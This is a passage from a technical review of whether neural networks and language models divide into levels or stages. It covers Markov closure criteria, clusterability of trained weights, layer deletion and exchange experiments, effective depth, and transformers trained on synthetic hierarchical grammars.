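The two groupings differ in how well the current group predicts the next one. If all four states are equally likely, knowing the current group in {1,2}/{3,4} gives 0.86 bits of information about the next group when ε = 0.01, and 0.03 bits when ε = 0.2. For {1,3}/{2,4} it always gives zero bits. Choosing between the groupings this way again depends on a quantity that decreases gradually as ε grows, as the halving time did.

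There are fifteen ways to divide four states into groups. For ε between 0 and 0.25, seven of them are closed:

- all four states together
- every state by itself
- the three ways of making two pairs
- {1,2} as a pair with 3 and 4 left separate
- {3,4} as a pair with 1 and 2 left separate

The other groupings are not closed. In {1,2,3}/{4}, for example, state 3 is more likely than state 1 to lead to state 4. At ε = 0.25, all fifteen groupings are closed, but knowing the current group does not help predict the next one.

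Rosas and colleagues recognise this problem. Pure noise passes their test, and a system that contains two copies of one process appears to have two levels when it has one. They therefore add a step that merges all histories that give the same predictions about the future, leaving the smallest machine that predicts as well as possible. Two closed levels with the same machine count as one computation. In the four-state example, this step reduces the seven closed groupings to two computations. Four groupings have a machine that tracks only whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and the other three have a machine with a single state, which computes nothing. The step therefore picks out the natural grouping, but it does so just as clearly at ε = 0.2 as at ε = 0.001.

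A grouping that fails the closure test can produce a sequence of groups that looks exactly like one from a grouping that passes, so testing closure requires access to the detailed states. Rosas and colleagues give a different four-state system, in which states 1 and 3 always lead to 1 or 2, and states 2 and 4 always lead to 3 or 4, with equal chances in each case. Someone who records only whether the system is in {1,2} or {3,4} sees fair coin tosses, even though the exact state determines the next group.

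### Closure without weak coupling

Closure and weak coupling often occur together. Rosas and colleagues consider a walker who moves at random around a network of tightly linked communities with weak links between them. The communities form a closed level because the walker's current community predicts the next one as well as the exact node does. When several communities have the same size, the size of the current community is another closed level, so the system has at least three nested levels: size, community and node. Their calculation relies on all links inside communities having one strength and all links between communities having another, but it doesn't require the links between communities to be weaker.

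In the four-state example, the two criteria disagree when ε exceeds 0.25. With ε = 0.49, the system switches groups 98% of the time. Links between the groups are then stronger than links inside them, the opposite of Simon's condition. Yet {1,2}/{3,4} is still closed, and the current group predicts the next one as well as it did at ε = 0.01.

All the links in a plain feedforward network run between layers, so a search for weakly coupled groups can't recover the layers as groups. It can find side-by-side sets of neurons that each span several layers, which means it tests for parallel parts rather than successive stages.

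A small change in the transition probabilities can also break exact closure. Suppose ε = 0.01 and state 1 becomes slightly more likely to lead to state 3, so its row is (0.49, 0.48, 0.02, 0.01). The grouping {1,2}/{3,4} is then no longer closed, even though knowing the exact state improves the prediction of the next group by less than a thousandth of a bit. Anyone who applies the criterion to a real system therefore has to decide how much extra information to ignore.

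Applying the theory to a large neural network is harder still, because it assumes a process that keeps running with unchanging statistics, whereas a feedforward network applies different weights at each layer and then stops. Rosas and colleagues add that the smallest predicting machine for a large system is hard to estimate in practice. There is also some doubt about what closure establishes. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea of higher-level phenomena across the sciences, finds it unclear how closure relates to novelty, another proposed mark of such phenomena.

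### Looking for clusters in trained weights

Weak coupling is easier to measure in a network because the weights are available. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated each neuron as a point and each weight as a link whose strength is the weight's absolute value. For networks that process images with small sliding filters, each point was a whole channel of neurons. An algorithm then divided the points into twelve clusters, favoring divisions with strong links within clusters and weak links between them.

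They scored each division with the normalised cut, or n-cut:

```
          sum over        weight of links leaving the cluster
n-cut  =  all clusters   ─────────────────────────────────────────
                          total link weight of the cluster's neurons
```

The denominator adds up the link weights of each neuron in the cluster, so a link inside the cluster counts twice, once for each end. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's link weight that crosses its boundary. For {1,2}/{3,4} in the four-state example, this share is 2ε if we count each state's link to itself once, which is the chance of leaving the group in one step. The n-cut therefore measures the same property that made Simon's rooms separate.

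A network could have a low n-cut merely because it has a few large weights and many small ones. To allow for this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network and compared its n-cut with the original's. They used 50 shuffles for most networks and 100 for large ones. The table shows some of their results, with each n-cut divided by twelve to give a share. Pruning means removing weak links, in this case 90% of them, and dropout means switching off random neurons during training.

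| Network | Share crossing, trained | Share crossing, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, pruned | 74% | 77% |
| Handwritten digits, pruned, with dropout | 70% | 77% |
| VGG-16, photographs | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| VGG, small photographs, no pruning or dropout | 68% | 32% |

Both digit networks had lower n-cuts than all 50 of their shuffles in each of five training runs. All six large photograph networks tested had lower n-cuts than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles. These results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the effects are small. ResNet-50's n-cut is only 1.4% below the average of its shuffles, although that is a gap of about 60 standard deviations. The trained networks' clusters are also far from independent. In the digit networks, well over half of a typical cluster's link weight leads outside it, compared with 2% in the four-state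 example at ε = 0.01.

In the last row of the table, by contrast, a network trained on small photographs without dropout or pruning was much less clusterable than its shuffles. When Filan and colleagues added both dropout and pruning, it became more clusterable than all of its shuffles. Whether the method finds clusters can therefore depend on details of training. After pruning, small image networks with sliding filters were generally not more clusterable than their shuffles.

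The choice of twelve clusters matters less, since repeating the digit experiment with four, seven or ten gave similar results. With two clusters, however, no network did better than all of its shuffled versions, so the method doesn't support dividing these networks in two.

Other experiments suggest that the structure comes from learning. Networks trained on random images and labels that they couldn't memorise were no more clusterable than their shuffles. When the random set was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than all of their shuffles. The pattern of links that survive pruning may explain less of the structure. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier study, reports that in digit networks trained without dropout, this pattern was on average less clusterable than a random one.

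Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained networks to give the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side in one image. A network could do this by recognising each digit separately and then combining the results. For comparison, they trained networks on pairs showing the same digit twice, where either half gives the answer. After pruning, all five networks trained on sums were more clusterable than every shuffled version of themselves, as were three of the five trained on matching pairs. The average gap between trained and shuffled n-cuts was about six times as large for sums (0.72 against 0.11).

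A related prediction failed. If different clusters handle different kinds of input, a network trained on two kinds should have clearer clusters than networks trained on either kind alone. The researchers mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines, which the network had to count. The n-cut for the mixture was 8.0, between 8.9 for digits alone and 7.4 for lines alone. They caution that the line pictures were artificial, so the result is weak evidence against the idea.

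### When wiring and function disagree

A boundary in the weights may not correspond to anything in the computation, because rescaling the weights can move the boundary without changing the function the network computes. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Suppose a hidden unit has one link from cluster A and one link to cluster B, both of weight 1. Multiplying the first weight and the unit's bias by 10 and dividing the second weight by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. The unit now has a strong link to A and a weak link to B, so a clustering algorithm will tend to put it with A. The opposite rescaling will tend to put it with B.

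Filan and colleagues normalise the weights to keep clusters meaningful when they train a network to have a low n-cut. They also tried a simpler method, strengthening the links inside arbitrary groups of neurons before training. In pruned networks trained on digits, this reduced the share of link weight crossing cluster boundaries from 74% to 48%, while test accuracy barely changed, from 98.4% to 98.3%. The task evidently permits quite different wiring, so clusters may reflect how a network started rather than the subtasks it has to solve.

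A weak link can also have a large effect. A weight of 0.01 carries a strong signal if the sending neuron has an activation of 1,000. Even a small signal can determine whether the receiving unit switches on if that unit is near its threshold. For example, if a unit switches on at 1 and its own cluster supplies 0.995, an extra 0.01 from outside the cluster will switch it on. *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises the general objection that small differences can have large consequences in nonlinear systems, which makes it hard to separate the influences of connected subsystems.

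Even perfectly separate clusters can invite the wrong labels. A Hopfield network is a model of memory in which neurons take the values 1 and −1 and settle into stored patterns. The weight between two neurons is the product of their values in each stored pattern, added up over the patterns and divided by the number of neurons. Suppose four neurons store two memories:

```
memory 1:   ( 1,  1,  1,  1 )
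memory 2:   ( 1,  1, −1, −1 )

weight between neurons 1 and 2 = (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5
weight between neurons 3 and 4 = (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5
every weight between the two pairs = (1 − 1) / 4 = 0
```

The four neurons form two pairs with no connections between them. Each of the network's two memories extends over all four neurons. The first pair stores what the memories have in common, and the second stores what distinguishes them. An analyst who knew that the network stored two memories might mistakenly assign one to each pair.

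Rosas and colleagues prove that in any Hopfield network of this kind, the similarities between the current activity and each stored memory form a closed level. These similarities are weighted sums over all the neurons, so no grouping of neurons would reveal them. In the small network, the two similarities and the average activities of the two pairs can be calculated from each other. Both descriptions are closed, although the first is based on the memories and the second on the wiring. Separate functions can likewise use different directions in the activations of the same neurons, so finding them requires tests on activations rather than weights.

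Weight clusters are supposed to indicate what neuroscientists call functional specialisation. He and colleagues define a part as specialised if a particular function consistently recruits it and not the rest of the system. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) compares this property with structural modularity, the separation visible in the wiring, in networks made of connected sub-networks. It reports that functional modularity increased with structural modularity, but that only very sparse connections between the sub-networks ensured it. A network could have moderately high structural modularity and almost no functional modularity. This is a warning for neuroscientists who hope to infer the brain's functions from a map of its connections, and equally for anyone who clusters the weights of an artificial network.

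## Whether the layers of a language model fall into stages

Here, a level means a stage. Clustering the weights can't reveal successive stages, so researchers instead disturb a model's layers and see how much its output changes, or track how its activations change from one layer to the next.

### Deleting, replacing and exchanging layers

If researchers delete a transformer layer, the residual stream passes on without that layer's output. They can also replace a layer with a copy of another one, or exchange two layers so that each runs in the other's place. These tests can give different answers. Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 10, layer A always adds 3, and layer B always adds 5:

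```
original order     A, B     10 + 3 + 5 = 18
delete A           B        10 + 5     = 15
replace A with B   B, B     10 + 5 + 5 = 20
exchange A and B   B, A     10 + 5 + 3 = 18
```

Exchanging the layers doesn't change the output, although they do different things and the output needs both. If A instead doubles the number, the original order gives 2 × 10 + 5 = 25 and the exchanged order gives 2 × (10 + 5) = 30, because the amount A adds now depends on whether B has already run. A claim that layers perform successive steps implies that their order matters, and exchanging them tests this.

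Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. They measured the KL divergence between the original and new outputs, and how often the model's top guess for the next token stayed the same. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original top-guess accuracy.

That range can't cover every layer, because deleting or exchanging the first layer ruined every model's predictions. The damaged models spread their probabilities over many tokens instead of repeating a single one. Exchanging the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. In the middle, exchanging neighbours did less harm than deleting a layer, which suggests that many middle layers don't depend on their neighbour's output. The test gives little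 evidence about layers further apart, because layer 10 might have to run before layer 30 even if it can be exchanged with layer 11.

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compared replacement with exchange (which Garcia calls interchange). Either layer in a pair can overwrite the other, so Garcia measured the KL divergence for both replacements and kept the larger value. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, Garcia tested all 276 pairs on 100 prompts and treated a value below 0.10 as a sign that the layers were similar. The paper reports that 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs met this standard and that the exception was the first pair, at 2.60. It also states that every pair involving the last layer exceeds 2.0. These claims conflict because the last two layers are neighbours, so the result for that pair is uncertain.

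Only 98 of the 276 pairs passed the same test. Most layers could stand in for a neighbour but not for a distant layer. Joining every pair of similar neighbours will therefore put almost the whole network into one stage, while requiring all the layers in a stage to resemble each other will produce several. The threshold matters too, since only 18 pairs fall below 0.05.

Garcia also used the tests to choose layers to delete, and measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, deleting layer 17, chosen using the exchange test, raised perplexity by 2.5%. Deleting layer 7, chosen using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares layers by whether they place the same inputs close together, raised it by 9.6%. When Garcia deleted three layers, perplexity rose by 10.2% using the exchange test and 24.3% using CKA. The layers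 with similar activations were therefore not the ones whose deletion did the least damage.

Replacement was also a much worse guide than exchange to which layers can be removed from Qwen3-8B, but the two tests tied in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tied in Llama even though exchange disturbed the output less than replacement for every neighbouring pair of layers, so a difference between the tests doesn't always make one a better guide.

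The models also differ in how similar their neighbouring layers are. In Qwen3-8B, replacing a layer with its neighbour gave an average KL divergence of 1.13 over the 32 pairs with finite values, whereas in GPT-2 Medium the divergence was below 0.10 for almost every pair. In two Pythia models, the gap between replacement and exchange grew during training, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the gap. Two layers can therefore be called equivalent only for a particular model and test.

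### The four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues took the sensitivity of the first and last layers as a clue and looked for other changes with depth. They studied 16 models from five families, with 12 to 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion weights, and proposed four stages:

| Stage | Proposed work | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join word pieces and nearby tokens into words and names | Deletion and exchange do severe damage, and attention favours nearby tokens |
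| Feature engineering | Build up meaning from context | Probes for meaning become more accurate, but the prediction stays vague |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn that meaning into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and the prediction narrows |
| Residual sharpening | Remove what blurs the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens become common, and MLP outputs grow |

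To study detokenization, they examined attention heads, the units inside an attention module that each draw on particular earlier tokens, and compared sequences ending in a four-token word with sequences that did not. One head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moved information from the earlier pieces of a word such as "refurbishments" to its last piece. Early layers in general also put a larger share of their attention on nearby tokens, although this share fell gradually with depth.

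Their evidence for feature engineering came from probes that classified whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. To check whether the model had settled on a prediction by the middle layers, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. The result was still a wide spread of possible next tokens. As with Program 2, successful probes don't establish that the model uses the meaning they detect.

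From about the midpoint, the logit lens's predictions moved steadily closer to the model's final predictions. Prediction neurons, whose output weights strongly favour a few tokens, appeared at about the same depth and were most common about 85% of the way through. To test whether these neurons work as a group, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict from the neurons' activations whether the next token would end in "-ing". The probes were more accurate with groups of neurons than with single ones, which fits the idea of an ensemble, although these probes have the same limitation.

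Some of the evidence for sharpening comes from an intervention that ran each of five consecutive layers twice. This made a model's predictions more confident when the five layers were in its second half. Repeating layers 80–90% of the way through the model also improved scores on standard tests. But the increase in confidence was not confined to the last few layers, so the experiment doesn't locate the boundary between ensembling and sharpening.

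The deletion results alone show that the early layers and, in many models, the final layers are sensitive to deletion, while the middle layers are robust, but they don't divide the middle in two. That division is based on the logit lens and the prediction neurons, so the count of four stages comes from combining several measurements, each with its own pattern of change. CKA also showed blocks of neighbouring layers with similar activations, but some similarity is inevitable because each layer inherits the whole residual stream from the one before.

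Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate and that one layer may do the work of several stages. Their curves are averages over many tokens, and individual tokens may be processed differently. The averages could therefore show a clear pattern even if few tokens went through the four stages at those depths.

### Other places to draw the boundaries

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano et al., 2025) proposes dividing the layers into three phases, based on three changes that appear together. The activations of one token become very large. Attention heads concentrate on a token that contributes little information, called an attention sink. The activations of all the tokens, taken together, vary mostly along a few directions, called a compression valley.

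They proved that one token with very large activations is enough to produce the compression. For example, suppose nine tokens have activation vectors of length 1 and a tenth has one of length 100. The tenth contributes 10,000 of the total squared length of 10,009, so at least 99.9% of the total lies along a single direction. The measurement would show strong compression even if the other nine tokens had kept all their detail.

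In this account, early layers mix information across tokens, middle layers compress it, and late layers refine it for the prediction. The phases begin and end where the enormous activations appear and disappear, so the boundaries can be observed. *SHISHULM* (Kumar and Srinivasan, 2025) puts them at about 20% and 85% of depth.

The compression phase is not universal. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) reports the three phases in an ordinary transformer, but finds no clear compression valley in models with gated attention, which can reduce the output of their attention modules. These models also had much weaker attention sinks. The middle phase may therefore reflect how a particular architecture handles attention rather than a step that language processing requires.

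In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) also describe three phases, which they call encoding, elaboration and output preparation. They averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens and calculated the cosine similarity between successive layers, which is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the similarity was 0.35–0.55 in the first phase, 0.70–0.85 in the second and 0.60–0.70 in the third.

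The paper reports that the phase boundaries fall at the same relative depths in three models, but it sets those boundaries by formula, at L/4 and 3L/4 rounded down, where L is the number of layers. They would therefore match in any model, and the paper describes no method for finding them in the data. It also measures how sharply the activations change direction between layers. This measurement peaks at 20–45% of depth, a range that lies on both sides of the 25% boundary.

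Training seems to produce the variation in similarity, since similarity stayed above 0.92 throughout untrained networks of the same design. The numbers still warrant caution because the study used 150 short prompts and models with at most 1.5 billion weights, and the caption to a graph of a separate result mentions "mock data".

A boundary near the middle has stronger support. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found one in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using ten grade-school maths problems. The layers' contributions, relative to the size of the residual stream, dropped sharply around the middle and grew again only in the last few layers. Up to about the same point, most layers partly cancelled what was already in the stream, and after it most layers strengthened what was there.

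They also skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what every later layer added:

```
                  length of (normal addition − addition after the skip)
relative change = ─────────────────────────────────────────────────────
                               length of normal addition
```

If a later layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) after the skip, the difference has length 3 and the normal addition has length 5, so the relative change is 0.6. The researchers recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts because a layer might matter only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the second half had much less effect on later layers than skipping one in the first half.

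They then skipped layers only at earlier token positions and looked for effects on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. Yet these layers were about as important as earlier ones for predicting the next token at their own position. They seem to adjust that prediction separately instead of building on each other's results. The logit lens supports this reading, because its predictions also start to approach the final ones around the middle. This boundary is more convincing than one based on similarity alone, because an intervention and several other measurements support it.

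Kumar and Srinivasan trained models with no attention in roughly the last third of their layers, adding MLPs to keep the number of weights about the same. With 1.5 billion weights, the modified model had a lower perplexity than an ordinary one (10.54 against 10.67), but with 350 million its perplexity was slightly higher (12.60 against 12.49). In smaller-scale tests, performance fell significantly once fewer than about half of the attention modules remained. Late layers evidently don't need to move information between tokens if the model is trained without attention there, though ordinary models may still use their late layers to do so.

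Another proposal concerns only some of the activity in the middle layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a set of representations that a model can report in words and use for deliberate reasoning. The paper compares this set to the workspace in global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of how information becomes available for reasoning and report. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary on the paper, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), places the model's workspace in a band of intermediate layers.

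Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that when researchers blocked this workspace, Claude still interacted normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. Fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly don't depend on the workspace. The layers in the band must therefore do other work at the same time, which a scheme that gives each layer one job would leave out.

| Proposal | Division | Boundaries, as a share of depth | Measurement | Origin of the boundaries |
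|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Four stages | After the first few layers, near 50%, and around 85–90% | Deletion, attention, logit lens and neuron types | Approximate changes in several trends |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Three phases | About 20% and 85% | Enormous activations | Where these appear and disappear |
| Pandey and colleagues | Three phases | 25% and 75% | Similarity of successive layers | A fixed formula |
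| Csordás and colleagues | Two halves | About 50% | Layer contributions, skipping and logit lens | Changes in the data |
| Gurnee and colleagues | One band | Intermediate layers | Representations the model can report | Where they found the workspace |

The two proposals with three phases look similar, but only one uses the data to locate its boundaries. The change near 50% falls in the middle phase of both. This is compatible with both proposals, because attention patterns, the size of activations and the certainty of predictions can change at different depths. But anyone who wants a single list of stages has to decide which of these properties matters most.

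### How the boundary moves with a model's size

If later layers mainly refine a prediction, a model has fewer layers for building new features than its total suggests. Researchers call this smaller number its effective depth. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured it in 12 models from the Qwen2.5 family, including versions with extra training in reasoning. They used three definitions of the layer where the change occurs:

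- The average direction of the layers' contributions changes from cancelling the stream to strengthening it.
- The KL divergence between the logit lens's prediction and the final one falls below half of its highest value.
- The overlap between the five likeliest tokens in the two predictions first exceeds 0.3.

The table gives the resulting effective depth as a share of all layers, for models trained to follow instructions, on grade-school maths problems.

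| Weights | Layers | Change of direction | KL divergence | Overlap of top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The boundary between stages often depends more on how it is defined than on the size of the model. In the model with 14 billion weights, defining it by the change of direction leaves 15 layers for refinement, while defining it by the overlap of top tokens leaves only two. The definitions can all describe the same process, because a prediction may start to improve at one layer and come close to its final form much later. But choosing a threshold other than 0.3, or a rule other than half-maximum, would move the boundary.

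Across all the models and tasks, the shares under the first definition range from 0.43 to 0.75 and don't rise steadily with model size, whereas the logit-lens shares rise somewhat. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are simple and somewhat unstable. Under the KL definition, the boundary for one small model was at layer 1 on grade-school maths, but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks.

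Csordás and colleagues compared models of different sizes more directly, using Qwen2.5 models with 28 and 48 layers. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so a layer halfway through the small model best predicted one halfway through the large model. They concluded that the larger model mostly spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

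The zigzag networks with five and ten layers show how this can happen with an exact function. The conclusion is less certain for trained language models, because one model's activations can predict another's even if the two compute them differently. The matching also doesn't require stages, since two models whose activations changed smoothly from start to finish could match at the same relative depths.

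### Whether harder tasks use more layers

A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If a model solves a problem through several dependent subtasks in one pass, it has to finish some before starting others. A problem with more steps might therefore make more use of later layers.

Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance. They measured importance by how much skipping the layer affected the processing of later tokens:

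```
depth score = Σ (layer number × importance) / Σ importance
```

If three layers have importance 2, 1 and 1, the score is (1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1) / 4 = 1.75. The score would be higher if the later layers were more important. The researchers calculated it for maths problems of increasing difficulty and for questions that required different numbers of linked facts, with 20 examples at each level. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

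They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on individual problems. They replaced the activations at one token and one layer at a time with an average over many examples, to see until which layer the model needed each token. In an arithmetic problem, it needed all the tokens until about the middle layer, and it needed the tokens for later steps of the calculation no longer than the others. The pattern was less clear for a question that linked two facts, but the second half of the model still contributed little to working out the answer.

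Hu and colleagues compared everyday text completion, grade-school maths and competition maths. Averaged over their 12 models, the change of direction came 62% of the way through the layers for text completion and 66% for both kinds of maths. In the three models with 14 billion weights, it came three to five layers later for grade-school maths than for text completion. So there may be a small difference between language tasks and maths, but the averages don't suggest that competition problems use more depth than grade-school ones.

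Models trained to write long chains of reasoning did not use more of their layers either. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models do better because they can reason over longer texts. A model runs through all its layers again for each token it writes, so it can write down the result of one step and use it in the next. It may therefore handle a harder problem by writing more tokens rather than by using more layers for each token.

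These results don't rule out subtasks within a single pass. A model could solve a longer chain of subtasks inside the first half of its layers without changing its depth score much. The difficulty ratings only roughly indicate how many steps a model needs, and 20 examples per level may be too few to detect a small effect.

Training can also change the pattern. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems, and later steps did use later layers. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that uses the same weights at several depths, so that a procedure learned for an early layer is also available later. It was stronger still when the models were trained to predict only the answers, not the questions. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on maths mostly failed to produce the effect, which suggests that its fixed use of depth comes at least partly from its earlier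 training.

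## Transformers trained on data with a known number of levels

Nobody has a correct list of the subtasks inside a pretrained language model, so researchers can't check their proposed stages against one. They can instead train small transformers on artificial sentences generated from a hierarchy whose levels they chose. In these experiments, a level is a row of hidden symbols in the data. The number of levels may differ from the number of steps in the algorithm that predicts the data and from the number of layers in the network.

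### A grammar with a chosen number of levels

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a small grammar with random rules. A hidden root symbol produces s symbols, each of these produces s more, and after L rounds the bottom row is a sentence of sᴸ tokens. The training data contain only this bottom row. Each level has an alphabet of v symbols, and each symbol can expand in m ways. No two rules at a level produce the same sequence of children, so a complete sequence determines its parent.

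For example, this grammar has L = 3, s = 2, v = 3 and m = 2:

```
level 3 to level 2    U → XX or YZ    V → XY or ZX    W → YY or ZZ
level 2 to level 1    X → pp or qr    Y → pq or rp    Z → qq or rr
level 1 to level 0    p → aa or bc    q → ab or ca    r → bb or cc
```

It can produce 384 of the 6,561 possible strings of eight letters. One of them is "abccbcca", which comes from this tree:

```
level 3                  V
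level 2          X               Y
level 1      q       r       p       q
level 0    a   b   c   c   b   c   c   a
```

### Evidence passes up and predictions pass down

Suppose a model sees the first seven letters, "abccbcc", and has to predict the eighth. The bottom row of rules allows a pair that starts with c to be "ca" or "cc", which leaves two candidates. An algorithm called belief propagation uses the whole tree and gives the exact probability of every candidate. For each hidden symbol it computes a belief, a list of v numbers that shows how well each possible symbol fits the evidence. In this example it takes five steps:

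1. Up to level 1: "ab" comes from q, "cc" from r and "bc" from p.
2. Up to level 2: "qr" comes from X.
3. Down to level 2: a pair that starts with X is XX or XY, so the second symbol is X or Y.
4. Down to level 1: the third symbol is p. If its parent is X, the pair is "pp", and if its parent is Y, the pair is "pq". The fourth symbol is therefore p or q.
5. Down to the token: the seventh letter is c. No pair from p starts with c, and the only one from q is "ca", so the eighth letter is a.

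Each step needs the result of the previous one, but a single step can handle all the symbols at one level. In general there are L − 1 steps up and L steps down, or 2L − 1 altogether. The root doesn't need its own step because the top rules already limit which pairs can occur at the level below.

When every sentence has a tree of the same shape, the position of the missing token determines which beliefs matter. For the eighth letter, they are X, p and c. A single function can turn these three directly into "a" without working out the possibilities at each level on the way down. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, credit this shortcut to *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, which constructed a transformer that parses such sentences and found that trained ones closely resembled it. Doshi and colleagues count L + 1 steps for the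 shortcut, so with L = 4 it takes five steps instead of seven for the same predictions. Merging all the downward steps into one would seem to leave only L steps, so even this count depends on what counts as a step.

Extra memory can also replace steps. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How transformers learn structured data*, used a similar grammar with four levels and 16 tokens, and trained transformers to fill in a missing token from the tokens on both sides. A natural version of belief propagation takes eight steps here, four up and four down. They designed an idealised transformer that needs only four layers, because it stores more numbers for each token and can prepare the downward messages during the upward pass. An earlier construction by Zhao and colleagues, for grammars whose trees vary, would need twice as many layers as there are tokens, or 32.

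Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained four-layer transformers that gave probabilities close to the exact ones. In a stricter test, they trained some transformers to identify the root from data without the higher-level correlations, then tested them on data that had these correlations. The transformers' accuracy dropped to match that of belief propagation that wrongly assumes the correlations are absent. This is good evidence that the transformers made the same inference, but it doesn't show how many steps they used, since a four-step version and an eight-step version would make the same errors.

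### Which algorithm the training data produce

Doshi and colleagues looked for the steps inside eight-layer transformers to explain why language models represent a sentence and its translation most similarly in their middle layers. They made pairs of artificial languages with L = 4, s = 2, v = 16 and m = 4. The two languages in each pair share their upper rules but have different symbols and rules lower down, so a sentence and its translation have the same hidden symbols near the top and different tokens at the bottom.

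For comparison, they built a theoretical network with one layer for each of the seven steps. Its first three layers add beliefs about higher and higher levels, and its last four work back down to the next token. After the network uses a belief, it halves that belief at each layer instead of deleting it, much as old information can linger in a residual stream. They chose halving partly because it matched the trained transformers better than immediate deletion did, so some of the agreement between the theoretical and trained networks comes from fitting.

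One comparison used information imbalance, which takes each sentence's nearest neighbour in one language's activations and checks how near that neighbour is in the other language's activations. The result approaches 0 if the nearest neighbours are the same and is about 1 if they are unrelated. In both the theoretical network and the trained transformers, the activations for translations were most alike in the middle layers, where the beliefs about shared symbols are. The other comparison used a linear map to predict each theoretical layer from each transformer layer. The errors formed a pattern like the one found when predicting one theoretical layer from another.

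The two algorithms put the greatest similarity at different depths. The full algorithm puts it in the middle, and the shortcut puts it at the second-last layer. Doshi and colleagues used this difference to classify transformers trained under different conditions:

- When sentences never mixed the two languages, the similarity pattern matched the shortcut.
- When each language-specific part of a sentence had a 10% chance of appearing in the other language, the pattern matched the full algorithm.
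- At intermediate rates of mixing, the amount of training data also affected which pattern appeared.

Their explanation is that the model has to work out which language's rules apply to each part of a mixed sentence, and this favours explicit downward steps. Whatever the reason, the same architecture and grammar rules can lead to different algorithms, which makes it hard to infer a network's subtasks from its task and architecture.

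A trained network may also use fewer levels than the data contain. As the training set grew, the loss (a measure of how poorly the predicted probabilities fit the correct tokens) fell in steps. Its plateaus matched the losses of belief propagation given only the lowest one, two or three levels of rules.

The theoretical network also suggests a way to separate what each layer adds from what it inherits. Because each layer passes on most of what it receives, Doshi and colleagues subtracted from each layer whatever a linear map could predict from the previous one. In the small transformers, what remained was more similar across languages in the first half of the network and less similar in the later layers. In two pretrained models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, the subtraction increased the similarity at most layers. The theory therefore correctly predicted a result in real models, although this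 doesn't show that those models run belief propagation.

### Extra layers stretch the computation

An eight-layer transformer has one more layer than the full algorithm has steps. Doshi and colleagues also trained transformers of other depths on the same data and found that the similarity profile kept its shape but spread over however many layers the network had. For example, a peak halfway through would fall at layer 4 of an eight-layer network and layer 8 of a sixteen-layer one, even though the deeper network has no more levels of grammar and hasn't learned a longer algorithm.

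Csordás and colleagues found a similar match by relative depth between two pretrained models, but nobody knew how many levels the models' training data had. Here the number is fixed, so stretching is a much more secure interpretation. It is still unclear how a single step stretches. The network could split it into smaller steps, build up the same belief gradually, or leave some layers nearly idle, and all three could produce a similar profile.

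### When the tree varies

The shortcut depends on knowing the shape of the tree in advance, which is rarely possible with natural language. In "I saw him with the binoculars", for example, either person may have the binoculars. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) studies a grammar with L = 3 in which each symbol has two or three children with equal probability. The grammar produces sentences of 8 to 27 tokens, and allows 1,872 tree shapes in total.

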